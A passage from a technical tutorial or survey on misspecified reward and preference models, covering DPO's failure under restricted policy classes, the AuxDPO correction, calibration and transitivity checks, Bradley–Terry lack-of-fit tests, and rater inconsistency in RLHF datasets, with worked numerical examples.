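| Result | Bounded if log-probabilities are strongly concave | No useful guarantee |

Both ways of measuring reward error can mislead. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can be very close in parameter distance but rank all policies in opposite order, or be very far apart but rank them identically. STARC assigns the largest possible error to a reward that reverses a person's preference between tea and coffee, even if the person hardly cares which they get. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because they wanted a measure that didn't depend on the environment where the reward would be used, and some environments magnify any small error.

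Skalse and Abate also object that strong concavity is hard to interpret, and that data seldom identify a unique reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid where concavity fails, because going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between. For a developer who needs one or two numbers in a well-understood environment, Hong and colleagues' experiments are probably the better guide. A neural network that can represent almost any reward is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Their theorems cover worst cases, though, and don't show how often fitting a reward would lead to choosing the 9,600 loan. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, which would help if the true reward is among those that remain.

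### Learning the behaviour model too

Since no one knows exactly how people plan, a developer might try to learn the behaviour model and the reward together. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The walker at the far corner might want the restaurant and plan only four blocks ahead, or might plan perfectly and not want it. They might even prefer the restaurant and systematically choose what they like least. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some of the wrong explanations are at least as simple as the right one. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases and rewards in two separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

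More recent work adds information from outside the demonstrations. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are known. Researchers could, for instance, pay people known amounts to walk to places at various distances, which would reveal the four-block limit. The method would then depend on people behaving the same way when unpaid. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers demonstrators who are still learning the task, a source of bias that Hong and colleagues had simulated in Lunar Lander.

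*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful guarantee for demonstrations from several environments. If the person acts as though pursuing a slightly wrong reward, the fitted reward does about as well in new environments as the person would, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal or whose behaviour is either more or less random than the modeller assumes. But the person must act on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment, and a short-sighted person doesn't. The walker, for example, ignores the restaurant from eight blocks away but heads straight for it from two.

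## Fitting preferences through a policy that cannot express the reward

The modeller who misjudged the walker was wrong about how the person behaved, but a fit can also go wrong when the modeller is right about that. Even if all raters share one reward and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the estimate will settle on a wrong answer when the model can't express that reward. This is a particular risk with DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the same parameters have to both describe the raters' preferences and generate the text.

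### The step that needs an unrestricted policy

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z$ cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the implicit reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$:

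$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the first step of this derivation. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best policy when the developer can choose any probability distribution over responses. A real language model can represent only a much smaller set of distributions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt has 10 billion possible two-token responses, which is more than the number of parameters in many models. The best policy that the network can produce is then generally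 not $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so rearranging that formula no longer recovers the reward.

DPO is a maximum-likelihood fit, so with unlimited data it converges to the pseudo-true value among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward isn't one of them, the result depends on how often each pair of responses is compared.

### A policy that favours the wrong response

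Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\bigl(\pi(A),\pi(B),\pi(C)\bigr)=\frac{(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1)}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}$$

The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it produces each response a third of the time and earns an average reward of 2. Raising $\theta$ favours A over B, lowering it does the opposite, and C's probability always lies between theirs. At $\beta=1$, the best unrestricted policy would produce A 24% of the time, B 67% and C 9%. No value of $\theta$ gives those probabilities, because C's is the lowest.

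Write $u=\beta\theta$. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $u$, $-u$ and 0. Raters prefer A to C, which calls for a positive $u$. They also prefer B to both A and C, which calls for a negative one. Suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons of A with C for every 5 of A with B and 5 of B with C. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$50\,[\sigma(u)-\sigma(1)]+10\,[\sigma(2u)-\sigma(-1)]-5\,[\sigma(-u)-\sigma(2)]=0$$

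and the solution is $u\approx 0.40$.

| | Raters | DPO fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 73% | 60% |
| A beats B | 27% | 69% |
| B beats C | 88% | 40% |

At $\beta=1$, the trained policy produces A 47% of the time, B 21% and C 32%. It favours the second-best response and produces the best one less often than before training. Its average reward is 1.90, less than the reference policy's. The calculation uses the raters' exact choice probabilities, so more comparisons in the same proportions would give the same policy.

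Changing how often each pair is compared can reverse the result. If all three pairs are equally common, $u$ is −0.43, B's probability rises to 48% and the average reward rises to 2.17. If A–B and B–C comparisons remain equally common, the fit favours A once A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. A developer who drew both responses from this reference policy would get equal frequencies and avoid the reversal. The reversal requires a dataset collected some other way, such as from another model's responses.

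Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference. In this example the result holds at any $\beta$, because the equation for $u$ doesn't contain $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy produces A 98% of the time and B 0.03% of the time. The average reward is 1.98, so a developer who tracked only the average would see almost no change even though the policy had nearly stopped producing the best response.

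### When a separate reward model helps

Two-stage RLHF could avoid this failure. A reward model that scores each response independently would recover the gaps between the rewards 2, 3 and 1 from the same comparisons, however unbalanced they were. Reinforcement learning would then try to find the $\theta$ with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. At $\beta=1$ this $\theta$ is about −1.0, where B has a probability of 66% and the policy's average reward is 2.42. If the reward model is accurate and the optimisation succeeds, the average reward can't fall below the reference policy's, because $\theta=0$ is always available and incurs no penalty.

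The advantage comes entirely from the reward model's greater flexibility. If the reward model could express only scores of the form $u$, $-u$ and 0, it would learn $u=0.40$ as DPO did, and the second stage would produce the same bad policy.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi, Zhou and colleagues separate the two restrictions. They assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and Bradley–Terry raters, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

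| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can do better |

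One set of three responses illustrates both middle rows. Let A and B have a true reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, with all pairs compared equally often. Suppose first that the policy has the form above, with C's probability always between A's and B's. Raising $\theta$ fits A's wins over C better but B's wins over C worse. The two effects cancel, so DPO stays at the reference policy at every $\beta$, with an average reward of 0.67. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward and $\beta=0.1$ gives nearly all the probability to either A or B, with an average reward close to 1.

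If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, C's score is always halfway between A's and B's. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. DPO with an unrestricted policy, however, learns to avoid C.

When the policy and the reward model are both too limited, a wrong reward can still be useful. For example, the only available reward model might score A, B and C at 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which wrongly puts A above B. With the same restricted policy and $\beta=0.1$, training on this reward moves probability towards A and away from C. The resulting policy has a value of 0.73 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

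DPO sometimes does better when raters compare responses from the current policy as training proceeds, a method called online DPO. Shi and colleagues give A, B and C rewards of 24, 12 and 0, set $\beta=1$, and limit the restricted policy to values of $\theta$ between −2 and 2. DPO on equally frequent pairs stops at $\theta \approx 0.76$, with an average reward of 15.8. Online DPO reaches $\theta = 2$, with an average reward of 21.0. As B becomes rarer in the policy's output, raters compare B with C less often, and those comparisons are the ones that pull the fit in the wrong direction. But with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues find numerically that online DPO stops at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO.

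### Which restriction is more common

Chatbot developers rarely make the reward model larger than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2022 in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy 175 billion. They argue that even a larger policy is more likely to be misspecified than the reward model, because the policy's task is harder.

A reward model reads a finished response and scores it. A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to an opening has to reflect everything that might follow. Suppose that the true reward is 1 if a response cites a source and 0 otherwise. After opening X, the reference policy cites a source half the time, and after opening Y, 10% of the time. The reward model needs only to recognise a citation. At $\beta=1$, however, the best policy must also raise the odds of X over Y by a factor of

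$$\frac{0.5e+0.5}{0.1e+0.9}\approx 1.59$$

even though neither opening earns any reward itself. To get every opening right, the policy has to encode how the reference policy tends to continue from each one.

This difference can matter even when both models are correctly specified. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a practical method for fitting the reward model has error at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, then, ignoring constants, the reward model needs about 70 comparisons to bring its bound down to 1, and DPO needs 1,000. But the reward model's bound shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows, so beyond roughly 14,000 comparisons the two bounds no longer show that the reward model has the smaller error. A second method for fitting the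 reward model keeps the advantage but is much harder to compute. The construction also gives both models the correct weights for the second token in advance. Unlike the errors caused by misspecification, the estimation error here disappears with more data.

Their experiments support the same conclusion but are small. They trained GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and quality comparisons, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When they weakened one but not the other, the results agreed with the table. When they weakened both, the two methods still differed, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward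 model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

### Adding variables the policy cannot see

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gopalan and colleagues look for a way to correct DPO itself. They start with what two-stage RLHF would do when $\beta$ is large and the policy moves only slightly. Write $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response $y$ fastest. For a small change in the parameters, the true reward affects the average reward only through

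$$E_{\text{ref}}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr]$$

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. Two reward functions with the same value of this average lead to the same small policy change, however much they differ otherwise.

In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, the direction is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The average is therefore (2 − 3)/3, and C's reward drops out. Near the reference policy, all that matters is that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, so adding 10 to both would change nothing.

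Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra variable $\delta$, which training adds to its implicit reward. A penalty keeps these offsets to the differences in reward that can't affect the policy:

$$-\frac1n\sum\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\text{average of }\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr\|^2$$

The developer discards the offsets after training. In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same offset, so the gap between them must come from the policy. This gives $2u=-1$, or $u=-0.5$. Setting the shared offset 1.5 higher than C's then lets the model fit all three pairs exactly, so how often each pair is compared no longer matters.

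| At $\beta=1$ | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A–C comparisons | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal frequencies | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF, correct reward | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should, because it is designed to find the solution for small policy changes. The theorem behind it guarantees a close match to two-stage RLHF only when $\beta$ is large enough. At $\beta=10$ the match is good, with AuxDPO giving $\theta=-0.050$ when the best value is $-0.053$, but training at that $\beta$ hardly changes the policy.

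The approximation can also miss an improvement. In Shi and colleagues' example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average that guides AuxDPO is zero, so AuxDPO leaves the policy where it started, as DPO does. Two-stage RLHF also stays there at large $\beta$, but when $\beta$ is below about a third, it improves the policy by moving towards either A or B. Gopalan and colleagues call the example degenerate because of its symmetry and contrast it with their own, where DPO makes the policy worse. The symmetry does make the example unusual, but their remedy, AuxDPO, still fails on it.

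### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with two benchmarks. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. They trained each model either on 80% of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a large general dataset of comparisons, and measured its accuracy as how often it rated the preferred response above the rejected one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model, for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

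| Model | Benchmark | Trained on the benchmark | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 57 → 63 | 8 → 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench v2 | 56 → 67 | 14 → 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | 40 → 46 | 6 → 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench v2 | 77 → 86 | 14 → 43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53 → 62 | 11 → 22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench v2 | 55 → 65 | −8 → 18 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every row. It also beat IPO and DPOP, two variants of DPO, except that IPO did slightly better with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. When Llama-3.1-8B had to write out its answers to MMLU-Pro, training on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its accuracy in some subjects, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in those two.

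These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting misspecification. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so in general the constraint is satisfied exactly only when every offset is zero, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. The implementation for large models applies the penalty to one small batch at a time and adds another term to stop the offsets shrinking to zero. The theorem doesn't cover this version. Separate offsets for each response might also help for a different reason, such as absorbing mislabelled comparisons that would otherwise distort the policy.

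The researchers got better evidence by restricting how much of each model they trained. If misspecification is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when the policy is least flexible. They report a significant advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last block or a small set of added weights within it, using 20 random seeds per setting. They didn't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, the method it is meant to approximate. With the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB or less for DPO.

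## Testing whether the fitted model matches the feedback

Gopalan and colleagues scored AuxDPO by how often it rated the preferred response above the other. Developers often report this accuracy for reward models too, using comparisons held out from training. But a model with the wrong reward can reach the highest accuracy any model could.

The earlier example with facts and polite phrases shows this. Each pair differed in either the fact or one phrase, and both fitted weights were positive, so the model scores the better response higher in every held-out pair of the same kind. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, its accuracy is 82.6%. No model could do better, because the rater chose the worse response in the other 17.4%. Yet the same weights rank a wrong answer with four polite phrases above a correct answer with none. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this error because no held-out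 pair compares a correct answer with a wrong one that has several more polite phrases.

Accuracy also does not measure the size of reward gaps. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy the same but greatly changes a policy trained with a KL penalty.

### Predicted and observed choice rates

A better first check is to compare predicted probabilities with raters' choices. The developer sorts held-out comparisons into bins by the reward gap between the two responses. In each bin, the average predicted probability that raters choose the higher-scoring response should match how often they chose it. The average size of the mismatch, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

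The listing order matters because some datasets always store the preferred response in the same position. Binning by the predicted chance that this position wins would then be pointless, since it always wins. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses this ordering, so its ten-bin diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error on the benchmark RewardBench. A baseline model had 70% accuracy and a calibration error of 27 percentage points. The paper's own reward model had 81% accuracy and an error of 11 points, and a version with further training had 91% and 5 points. Calibration improved along with accuracy, but the model with 81% accuracy still had a sizeable error in its probabilities.

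*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3 points on another benchmark. It first converts each score gap $d$ into a probability $\sigma(ad+b)$, fitting $a$ and $b$ on half the data and testing on the other half. The resulting probabilities are useful as confidence estimates, but the fitting hides errors in the scale of the raw scores. If every score were ten times too large, $a$ would come out ten times smaller and the calibration error would stay the same. A developer who plans to train a policy on the raw scores should therefore check their calibration without this rescaling.

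Even then, a small calibration error is weak reassurance. With the three responses and careless raters, the predictions were off by only about two points, but the fitted gaps were 24% too small. For the widest gap, the discrepancy would reach two standard errors only with about 560 held-out comparisons.

Errors can also cancel within a calibration bin. In the cycle where each of three responses beats the next 60% of the time, a model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair predicts 50% for every pair. If the order within each pair is random, the first response wins 50% of the time, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

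The developer should therefore repeat the comparison for separate groups of raters. In the joke example, the model matches the overall vote exactly, although people who like the joke choose it 73% of the time and people who hate it almost never do. To find this out, the developer has to record who gave each answer and group the raters in a way that separates the two kinds of people. Splitting them by age would not reveal the difference if both kinds were equally common at every age.

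Developers can also group responses by the chatbot that wrote them. *CHARM* (2025) compares how often a reward model favours each chatbot's responses with how often people do. It estimates people's preferences from scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It then adjusts the reward model to correct for chatbots that the model overvalues. The adjustment also improved agreement with people on two chatbots that were not used to make it.

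### Whether log-odds add up around triples

To look for cycles directly, a developer can pick triples of responses and have raters compare each pair within a triple many times. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. The standard error of one log-odds estimate from $n$ comparisons with win rate $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and the squared standard error of the sum is the sum of the three squared standard errors.

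For the 60% cycle with 100 comparisons per pair, the sum is 1.22 with a standard error of 0.35, which is strong evidence against Bradley–Terry. A milder violation takes more data to detect. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, the sum is 0.41, and it takes about 300 comparisons per pair to put that two standard errors from zero. Checking 20 triples that thoroughly would take 18,000 comparisons. Ordinary chatbot data is unsuitable for this test because most pairs appear only once.

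The same comparisons can help show what is wrong with the model. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition than additive log-odds. It requires that if raters prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer the better response in the more one-sided of those two pairs. The careless raters satisfy this, since they prefer A to C 93% of the time and choose the better response in the other pairs 84% of the time. But their log-odds for A over C differ from the sum of the other two by 0.71. Meeting the weaker condition without additivity suggests a wrong link function, though pooling people who disagree mildly could also produce this pattern. If the weaker condition fails too, changing the link function won't help.

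Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the weaker condition with language models as the raters. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers repeated each pair with four wordings and in both orders. They measured the average violation of the condition and compared it with the violation expected by chance if raters had one score per item and any increasing link function. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases, and the violations remained significant when they held wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. The result matters to developers who use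 language models in place of human raters, but it isn't evidence about people.

Counting cycles among single choices is easier but less informative. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o as a judge, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A Bradley–Terry rater who values three answers equally would produce a cycle 25% of the time by chance, so these rates alone don't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

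Combining all the pairs in one test gives more power. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) does this, mainly for numerical outcomes such as margins of victory, by measuring how far each pair's average result lies from the difference between the two fitted scores. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and only two cyclic triples, this test detected the lack of fit 82% of the time, while the classical count of cycles detected it 8% of the time. The test also rejected a single scale of team strength in each of nine professional basketball seasons.

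Singh and Davidov also prove that their test has no power when the compared pairs contain no closed triple. Similarly, a test of the Bradley–Terry model can't detect misfit when the compared pairs form no loops. Pukdee and colleagues' condition for an exact fit covers only pairs that occur in the data, so without loops some set of rewards always satisfies it.

### Refitting with different comparison frequencies

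If the model is correctly specified, how often each pair is compared affects only the precision of the fitted rewards. Refitting with different comparison frequencies should then change the rewards only by sampling error. A larger change means the model is misspecified.

The developer can do this without new data by weighting each comparison in the likelihood, for example by one divided by the number of times its pair appears. To judge the movement, the developer resamples the comparisons with replacement a few hundred times, fits the model both ways each time, and takes the standard deviation of the difference. Combining the two fits' separate standard errors as if they were independent would give the wrong figure, because both fits use the same answers and their errors are correlated.

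In the three-response cycle with 100, 900 and 900 comparisons, the original fit puts B's reward 0.59 above A's. Refitting with equal weights reduces the gap to zero. The standard error of that change is about 0.11, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

The gaps between scores matter as much as their order. In the example with three responses and careless raters, changing how often each pair was compared changed the gaps but not the ranking. Most pairs appear only once in a neural reward model's training data, so the developer can instead reweight broader categories, such as topics or the chatbots that wrote the responses. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores, so the developer needs several runs with the data's original weighting as a baseline.

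Reweighting can expose a wrong link function, cycles or missing features, but it doesn't show which of them is to blame. It also can't change a fit that already matches every observed win rate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, whose win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Only four pairs ever meet:

| Game | First player wins |
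|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 3 beats player 5 so consistently that it gets a rating of 4.60, compared with 0.89 for player 2. Yet player 2 would win 60% of games between players 2 and 3, who haven't met. With 10,000 simulated games, the researchers' bootstrap intervals ran from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Because these intervals don't overlap, a developer would have strong statistical grounds for trusting the wrong order. Only games between players who haven't met would reveal the mistake.

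### A likelihood-ratio test with added features

When most pairs are rare, a developer can instead add variables that should be irrelevant if the model is correct, and see whether they improve its predictions. Tang and colleagues tested Bradley–Terry this way:

1. Swap the listing order of the two players in each game with probability one half, to average out any advantage from moving first.
2. Split the games at random into two halves.
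3. Fit Bradley–Terry ratings $s_i$ to the first half, with a penalty on large ratings.
4. On the second half, fit new ratings $\theta_i$ by maximum likelihood. Then fit them again with two extra terms, so that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j+\alpha_1 s_i+\alpha_2 s_j)$.
5. Calculate $\Lambda$, twice the increase in log-likelihood from adding the extra terms.
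6. Compare $\Lambda$ with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1.25 to allow for the large number of ratings. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 7.5.

They report rejecting Bradley–Terry on all eight of their datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and Chatbot Arena. The statistic was 37 for tennis, 142 for Scrabble and 2,020 for chess. For Chatbot Arena, which had 129 chatbots and 1.5 million votes, the reported p-value was 0.001.

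The features in step 4, however, add only a multiple of $s_i+s_j$, because the new ratings can already absorb any multiple of $s_i-s_j$. The added term amounts to a bonus for the player listed first. Step 1 makes the listing order random, so there is no such bonus to find, whether or not Bradley–Terry is correct. With exact fits, the test should almost never reject. The large statistics may therefore come from inexact fitting of thousands of ratings, and they are weak evidence against Bradley–Terry.

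The results for Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone are more credible. These two datasets have the fewest players, and the test using the features in step 4 did not reject the model on them, as the algebra predicts. Tang and colleagues then learned two numbers, $u$ and $v$, for each player from the first half and added the products $u_iv_j$ and $u_jv_i$ as new features. The difference between these products can represent cycles, which ratings can't.

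In another version of the test, the added features are ratings that the researchers updated after every game. This version rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets at the faster of two update speeds, with a statistic of 819 for Chatbot Arena. But players whose strength changes over time would also cause a rejection, even if Bradley–Terry described each day's games perfectly.

For a reward model, a natural feature to test is the difference in length between two responses. The developer fits $\sigma(c\,(r_A-r_B)+\alpha\,(\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B))$ to held-out comparisons and tests whether $\alpha$ is zero. If it isn't, the reward model over- or underestimates how much raters prefer longer responses. The test detects only mismatches that the chosen features can represent, so it won't reveal a problem with politeness unless the developer includes a feature for it.

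### Asking the same rater again

None of these checks shows whether a rater would give the same answer next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers in RLHF datasets don't reflect stable preferences. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored on a scale of about 100 points, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

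Among 281 pairs of PluriHarms ratings on prompts with similar meanings, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of it. These percentages probably overstate how inconsistent the raters were, because some of the similar prompts did differ in harmfulness. In PRISM, someone scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 such exact repeats but selected them for being inconsistent, so the rate of inconsistency can't be estimated from them.

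These repeats occurred by chance in existing data, but a developer can plan them by showing a small share of pairs to the same person again in a later session, with the order reversed. Some disagreement is normal, because a rater who prefers A with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is only 61% for a reward gap of 1. The developer can then compare the observed agreement with the agreement that the fitted model predicts. For the joke, the model predicts 50%, but if the population were divided between mild fans and people who hate it, raters would repeat their answers 72% of the time. The excess is due to differences between raters. Remembering the first answer would also raise agreement, so the sessions shouldn't be too close together.

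Inconsistent answers don't necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters gives a better reward model. They also point out that repeating questions can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. For example, one rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both would answer repeated questions consistently.

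### Robust standard errors and targets that don't need the model

Suppose the checks fail and the developer keeps the model anyway. Robust standard errors can at least give its estimates honest margins of error. For one parameter, they use the variance $V/(nJ^2)$ from Geyer's large-sample result. With several parameters, the curvature $J$ and the slope variance $V$ are matrices, and the formula becomes

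$$\frac{1}{n}\,J^{-1}VJ^{-1}$$

Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. The developer can calculate $J$ and $V$ from the fitted model without refitting it.

The correction matters most when each person answers many questions, because one person's answers aren't independent of each other. The developer therefore adds up each person's slopes before calculating $V$. Suppose 100 people each decide about the joke ten times, and the joke wins 51.2% of the choices. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% interval for its reward of about −0.08 to 0.17. Grouping the answers by person widens it to about −0.23 to 0.33. Neither interval contains the joke's mean utility of −2.3, and recruiting more people would shrink both intervals around 0.05.

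Another option is to estimate something that has a clear meaning whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines a chatbot's score as a function of the raters' choice probabilities, averaged over prompts. The function can be the Borda score, for example, or the log-odds fit that counts every pair once. A flexible classifier first estimates the choice probabilities, and a second step uses the raters' answers to correct its errors. For one pair of chatbots, the corrected win rate is the average over prompts of

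$$\hat\mu(x)+\frac{S}{\pi(x)}\bigl(y-\hat\mu(x)\bigr)$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted probability that the first chatbot wins on prompt $x$, $S$ is 1 if a rater compared the two and 0 otherwise, $\pi(x)$ is the chance of such a comparison, and $y$ is 1 if the first chatbot won.

Suppose the classifier predicts that the first chatbot will win on 70% of 1,000 prompts, with the same 70% probability for each. Raters judge a random 200 of them, so $\pi$ is 0.2, and the first chatbot wins 120, which is 20 fewer than the predicted 140. The errors therefore add up to −20. Dividing by 0.2 gives −100 across all 1,000 prompts, or −0.10 per prompt, which lowers the estimate to 60%. The classifier used for each prompt has to be trained on other prompts, so that it can't memorise the answers used to correct it.

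In simulations with samples of 1,000, nominal 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true values 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. For the log-odds scores, the figures were 90% and 9%. The corrected log-odds scores were more accurate than an estimator that assumed Bradley–Terry when the simulated preferences departed from that model, and less accurate when they followed it.

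The method becomes unstable when some pairs are very unlikely to be compared, because it divides by $\pi(x)$. It also assumes that, given the prompt and the pair, whether a comparison exists doesn't depend on the answer. Even a valid interval only describes the Borda score, so the joke would still win.

### Why a significant rejection does not measure harm

A test statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. A likelihood-ratio test can compare the Bradley–Terry fit for the three responses and careless raters with a model free to match all three win rates. Its statistic would average about 6 with 1,000 comparisons and about 500 with 100,000. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy loses the same amount of true reward in both cases, earning an average of 3.51 instead of 3.70.

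With 1.5 million votes, even a trivial departure from the model can be statistically significant. In Chatbot Arena, the features that led to the rejection improved the average log-likelihood by less than 0.0001 per vote. For comparison, giving each side a 50% chance on every vote yields an average of −0.69. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a model that can mix several orderings. For Gemma 4 31B, it put practically all the weight on one ordering in three of the four tasks, although the violations of transitivity were significant. The violations may be small, or of a kind that a mixture of orderings doesn't capture.

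A test can also fail to detect misspecification that does serious harm. In the five-player example, Bradley–Terry ranks the players in the wrong order even though it fits the four observed win rates exactly. Because the fit is exact, no test on those games can reject the model, however many games are played.

How to measure harm depends on what the developer will use the rewards for. If the developer will use them to rank responses, they can collect direct comparisons between the responses near the top, especially pairs that raters have never seen together. If the developer will use them for training, they can train one policy on the original rewards and another on the reweighted ones, then ask new raters to compare the two policies' responses.

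## Deciding between a simple model and a more detailed one

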